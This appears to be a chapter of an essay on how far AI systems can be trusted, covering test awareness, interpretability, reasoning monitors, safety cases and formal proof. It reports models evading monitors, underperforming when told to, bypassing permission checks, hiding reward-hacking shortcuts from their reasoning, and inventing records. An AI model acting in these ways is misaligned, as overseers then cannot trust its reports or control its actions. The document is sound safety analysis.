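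Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models. It detected Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no sign of deliberate underperformance or long-term deception.

That is reassuring about ordinary work, but a capable model may be able to evade a monitor. GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They don't show that the model does this on its own, but they make a clean monitoring record weaker evidence than it would be for a model that couldn't evade monitors.

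### How much to discount a test result

Awareness of being tested may often make no difference to how a model behaves. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. They therefore recommend that testers who only want to find as much bad behaviour as possible spend their computing budget on longer tests instead of more realistic ones. Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B refused only slightly more often when it mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned no test. However, a model that gamed evaluations skilfully would also rarely appear to do so.

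How much to discount a test result probably depends on the behaviour being tested. An agent that misreads a date in a booking is unlikely to read it correctly just because it recognises a test, so most of the success rates in earlier sections may need little adjustment. Results on refusals, honesty and respect for limits deserve more suspicion, because training directly rewards these behaviours and a grader's preferences are easy to guess.

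To settle the question, researchers would need to measure both bracketed terms in the formula on the same model and the same tasks. So far, the best detection scores come from leading commercial models that researchers asked directly whether they were being tested, while most experiments on behaviour used smaller open-weight models.

A developer could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to measure f_R − f_T. The developer would train one copy of a model on documents that describe a certain kind of request as a test, and another copy on documents that describe it as real, then give both copies the same requests. Two more copies, trained on unrelated documents, would show how much the training itself changes behaviour. To estimate q − r, the developer could compare how often the original model treats replayed and live requests as tests, judging by both its internal states and what it writes.

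If the two copies failed equally often, testers could stop worrying about whether the model recognised their tests. Even a small difference could matter for demanding uses. Suppose an agent never fails when it suspects a test and fails 0.5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real requests for tests, it will fail once in 2,000 tests and once in 250 real requests. A company using it to sort holiday photographs could ignore the difference, but one that needed a 99.9% success rate would approve the agent based on its tests, and the agent would then fail four times as often as the company could accept.

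## Whether trust requires knowing how the system works

Tests on a hospital's own patients could not distinguish between the two pneumonia programs described earlier, one of which used the shadow on the X-ray and the other the machine that took it. But anyone who could read the two numbers inside each program, a and b, would know which one would fail at a hospital where staff use the portable machine for everyone. A language model has billions of such numbers, and nobody can read them this way. People disagree about whether relying on it is justified despite this.

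### The case for understanding

The argument that trust requires understanding has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cover only a sample of the situations a system will meet.
2. To be confident about the rest, people need a reason to expect the same behaviour there.
3. Only knowledge of why the system behaves as it does can supply that reason.
4. Nobody knows enough about why large language models behave as they do.
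5. People therefore can't justifiably rely on these models beyond the situations they have tested.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words, or why it sometimes makes a mistake despite usually being accurate. Developers therefore can't put firm limits on its errors, and he gives this as a reason companies avoid such models where a few mistakes could do great harm. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. Mortgage lenders, for example, must be able to explain their decisions.

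Amodei thinks the problem is worst with deceit. He compares looking for it in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers may reveal something, but no one should depend on them.

The weakest premise is that only knowledge of the mechanism can justify confidence about untested situations, because random sampling can justify it too. If an airline draws 3,000 refund requests at random from those it receives, and its agent handles all of them correctly, the airline has good evidence that the agent will handle nearly all other requests of the same kind correctly, even if it doesn't know how the model works. This evidence is not enough if the requests change, if the airline needs a failure rate too low to test, or if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The case for requiring understanding is strong in those circumstances and fairly weak for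 a narrow, stable job.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Several writers on medical ethics have used such cases to defend black-box AI, meaning systems whose workings people can't follow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

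1. An explanation is a good reason for trust only if the theory behind it is correct and fairly complete, as when an engineer explains why a bridge will hold.
2. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong.
3. A clinical trial can establish that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.
4. Patients suffer when doctors choose a less accurate tool because it is easier to explain.
5. Doctors should therefore prefer the more accurate tool, for the specific tasks on which tests have established its accuracy.

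Medical theories can mislead. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, researchers stopped giving beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because those who took them developed more cancer than those who didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use.

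The conclusion covers only uses that someone has tested, and a case involving asthma shows why that restriction matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually send people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowers their death rate. The prediction was therefore correct for patients who receive the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would endanger people with asthma.

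Defenders of black boxes reply that the hospital should use the program only for the question its data can answer. They are right, but someone first has to notice that there are two questions. A high accuracy score on past patients would not have revealed the difference, but a doctor who saw that the program treated asthma as a good sign would probably have been suspicious. Even partial knowledge of what a system relies on can help people decide what to test.

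*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews arguments from both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defended a more general version of the same idea for computer simulations. A large simulation involves so many steps that no human could follow and check them all. If justified belief required such a check, scientists could not justifiably believe any large simulation. Durán and Formanek's answer, which they call computational reliabilism, has three premises:

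1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. A computer simulation can be a reliable process even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. Evidence from outside the calculation can establish that a particular simulation is reliable.
4. Researchers can therefore be justified in believing its results without following its steps.

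The idea that reliable processes justify beliefs comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrated it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow. In the traditional form of the theory, nobody has to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this knowledge, so a researcher who relies on a method for checking simulations must be able to give reasons for trusting the method. Those reasons may need further reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

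They list four kinds of outside evidence. Each is available for language models, but in a weaker form:

| Evidence | Simulation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Programmers check that the code solves the intended equations, then compare the results with measurements | No equations describe the intended behaviour, so testers can only compare results with known answers |
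| Robustness analysis | Simulations with different designs give the same result | Models from different developers agree, but they may share mistakes from similar training text |
| Track record | Earlier uses succeeded or failed | A new version makes much of the record out of date |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge whether the results are plausible | Specialists can judge single answers but have little experience of how the model fails |

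Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other modelled the movement of whole populations. When two such different designs agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of either.

Scientists also understand simulations better than the argument suggests. They can't follow every step of a run, but they wrote the equations and know why those equations should describe an epidemic. Developers of language models have no comparable account of why the weights should give correct answers. Durán and Formanek say their approach extends to other uses of computers if there are suitable ways to establish reliability. For a language model, nearly all the evidence of reliability has to come from testing and the track record.

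### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug company sells the same molecule that went through the trial, but an AI developer may replace a model several times a year. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested and act differently, which a drug can't do.

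Drug trials test a defined use, such as one dose for one illness in adults. Doctors often treat patients who differ in age or general health from those in the trial, and they have to judge whether the difference matters. But the uses of a general AI assistant vary far more. It may receive a question about tax and then a request to delete files. An agent that only handles refunds is much closer to a drug with an approved use.

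The comparison with human workers has similar limits. Nobody can explain how a clerk's brain reaches a decision, and clerks' own explanations may be rationalisations. But managers know from long experience that tired clerks misread figures and new ones don't know the rules, so they have some idea of what to check. Experiments by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed that such expectations can mislead people who apply them to language models. Every copy of a model may also make the same mistake, whereas clerks' mistakes differ.

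*The Beauty of Something Grown* cites steam engines as another precedent, since people used them long before thermodynamics explained them. But the builders of steam engines could see what each valve and piston did and lacked only the general theory. Developers of language models know exactly what arithmetic the model performs but have trouble saying what each part is for, so they can't find a faulty part the way a mechanic finds a cracked valve.

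These comparisons support relying on an unexplained model when its owner keeps to one version, limits it to a narrow use, tests it under realistic conditions and watches for harm after deployment. An airline's refund agent could meet these requirements, but a general assistant with access to someone's email and bank account could not.

### What researchers can learn from inside a model

Many of a model's neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated words and ideas, so interpretability researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to a single idea. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million found would be at most about 3% of the total.

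In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how features affect one another as a model answers one question. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

1. Researchers ask the model a question, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and record its internal activity.
2. They use a second network to translate that activity into features, and label each feature according to the text that activates it.
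3. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and keep only the strongest links.
4. They change a feature inside the model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Amodei describes a "Dallas" feature that activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". If that account is right, replacing the Texas activity with California activity should change the answer to Sacramento. Without such a check, the account would be plausible but untested.

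A graph covers one question at a time. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of these chains of features, which he calls circuits, and that he expected a model to contain millions. Feature labels can also be wrong. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text or to something unrelated. Researchers who used the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than with simpler methods.

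In autumn 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. From preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but doesn't think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody knows whether the techniques work on leading companies' models with unpublished designs.

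Even an excellent account of how a model works may miss rare failures. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its average prediction error by only 2.9%. But that average would hardly change if some of the removed activity mattered in just one request in a million. Researchers would have to compare a simplified account with the real model on about 30,000 varied requests to show that the two disagree on fewer than one in 10,000, which is the same sampling problem they hoped to avoid by looking inside the model.

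### Interpretability as a check on tests

Researchers can learn something useful from a model's internal activity without a complete account of the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that it was being tested, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Suppression has side effects, so 8% may not be the true rate, but 0% was clearly not a safe figure to rely on.

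Anthropic has also tested whether auditors can find a flaw they don't know about. One team trained a flaw into a model and gave the model to four other teams to investigate. Amodei reports that several found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A clean audit is weaker evidence than a discovery, and how much weaker depends on how often the method finds real flaws. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds such flaws 60% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is

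(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

The audit has more than halved the developer's doubt but hasn't removed it. The 60% would have to come from exercises like Anthropic's, and a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Two leading teams have shifted towards such practical uses. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their group at Google DeepMind was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's output doesn't mention and finding the causes of incidents. Full understanding may still be possible, but a company that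 deploys a model today can't wait for it.

Knowing how developers trained a model is a poor substitute for knowing how it works, because the model may not have learned the general rule behind its training examples. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests. The model then misbehaved less on that test but did no better in separate audits, so the training had made the test less informative without making the model much safer. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably had a broader effect.

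### Written reasoning as evidence

People and monitoring programs can read a model's written reasoning without special tools. But this text is also an output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it describes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning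 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, a monitor that caught every mention would have missed 11 shortcuts at the start and 46 at the end.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably made the model stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

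Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this affected what the model writes.

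Written reasoning is still useful for catching problems. Even after the accidental penalty, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts that Google's model took appeared in its written reasoning. A mention of a shortcut is strong evidence that the model took one, but the lack of a mention only weakly suggests that it didn't.

The absence of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning is stronger evidence when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing its reasoning out. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Argon can often evade monitors of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A monitor is therefore more likely to catch an elaborate plan than a simple shortcut. However, models are becoming able to do more without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and gives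 this as one reason to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

### Safety cases

A safety case, like those Waymo prepares for its releases, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, which may come from tests, knowledge of how the system works or limits on its operation. OpenAI plans to use adversarial audits as a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents search for situations where a model misbehaves. The agents have already caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

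Some claims need no evidence about the model. For example, a short program can enforce the refund limits described earlier, which caps what the airline's agent can pay out in a day however badly the model behaves.

Other claims require the author to combine evidence. Suppose the airline wants fewer than one wrong refund in 100,000 requests. To show this directly, it would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. It could instead add a separate program that checks each refund, and test the two parts separately:

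- The agent handles 3,000 requests without a mistake, which puts its error rate below 1 in 1,000.
- The checker catches all of 300 planted errors, which puts its miss rate below 1 in 100.

Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100,000, after only 3,300 trials. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the airline can be about 90% confident that both hold.)

The reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the checker catches the agent's real errors at least as often as the planted ones. If an ambiguous fare rule misleads both programs, the true rate of wrong refunds could be close to 1 in 1,000. To justify the assumption, the airline has to know something about how each program works or test them together far more. The safety case adds no observations, but it lets the airline draw a stronger conclusion from the ones it has and makes clear which assumption critics should challenge.

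A safety case can also show that the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the main claim depends on ten smaller claims and the airline is 95% sure of each, it may be only 50% sure that all ten are true. A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to overlook such weaknesses, so safety cases work best when outsiders can examine both the argument and the evidence.

### What formal proof can cover

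Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets a written requirement for every permitted input, including those nobody has tested. It suits short programs such as the one that enforces the refund limit. Researchers can also apply it to small neural networks. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

h = max(0, 2x − y)

output = 3h + 1

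The value of 2x − y is always between −1 and 2, so h is always between 0 and 2. This short calculation shows that the output is between 1 and 7 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

The method becomes less precise as networks grow. Suppose two neurons both have the value x, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only the range of each neuron doesn't record that the first two are equal, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. In a network with billions of weights, this imprecision builds up until the limits are too wide to be useful. More exact methods exist, but they require far too much computation for a large language model.

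Someone also has to write the requirement in mathematical form, a problem that a faster computer would not solve. This is easy for "no refund exceeds $200" but not for "the agent treats customers fairly". Even if an airline proves that its agent never refunds more than the booking record shows, customers will still receive the wrong amount whenever the record is wrong.

For some tasks, developers can ask for a proof of each result instead of proving anything about the model. An agent might write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a much simpler program could check the proof. The user then has to trust the checker and the specification, but not the agent. This works for code and mathematics, but not for questions like whether an airline was right to refuse a customer's complaint, because no program can check a proof of that.
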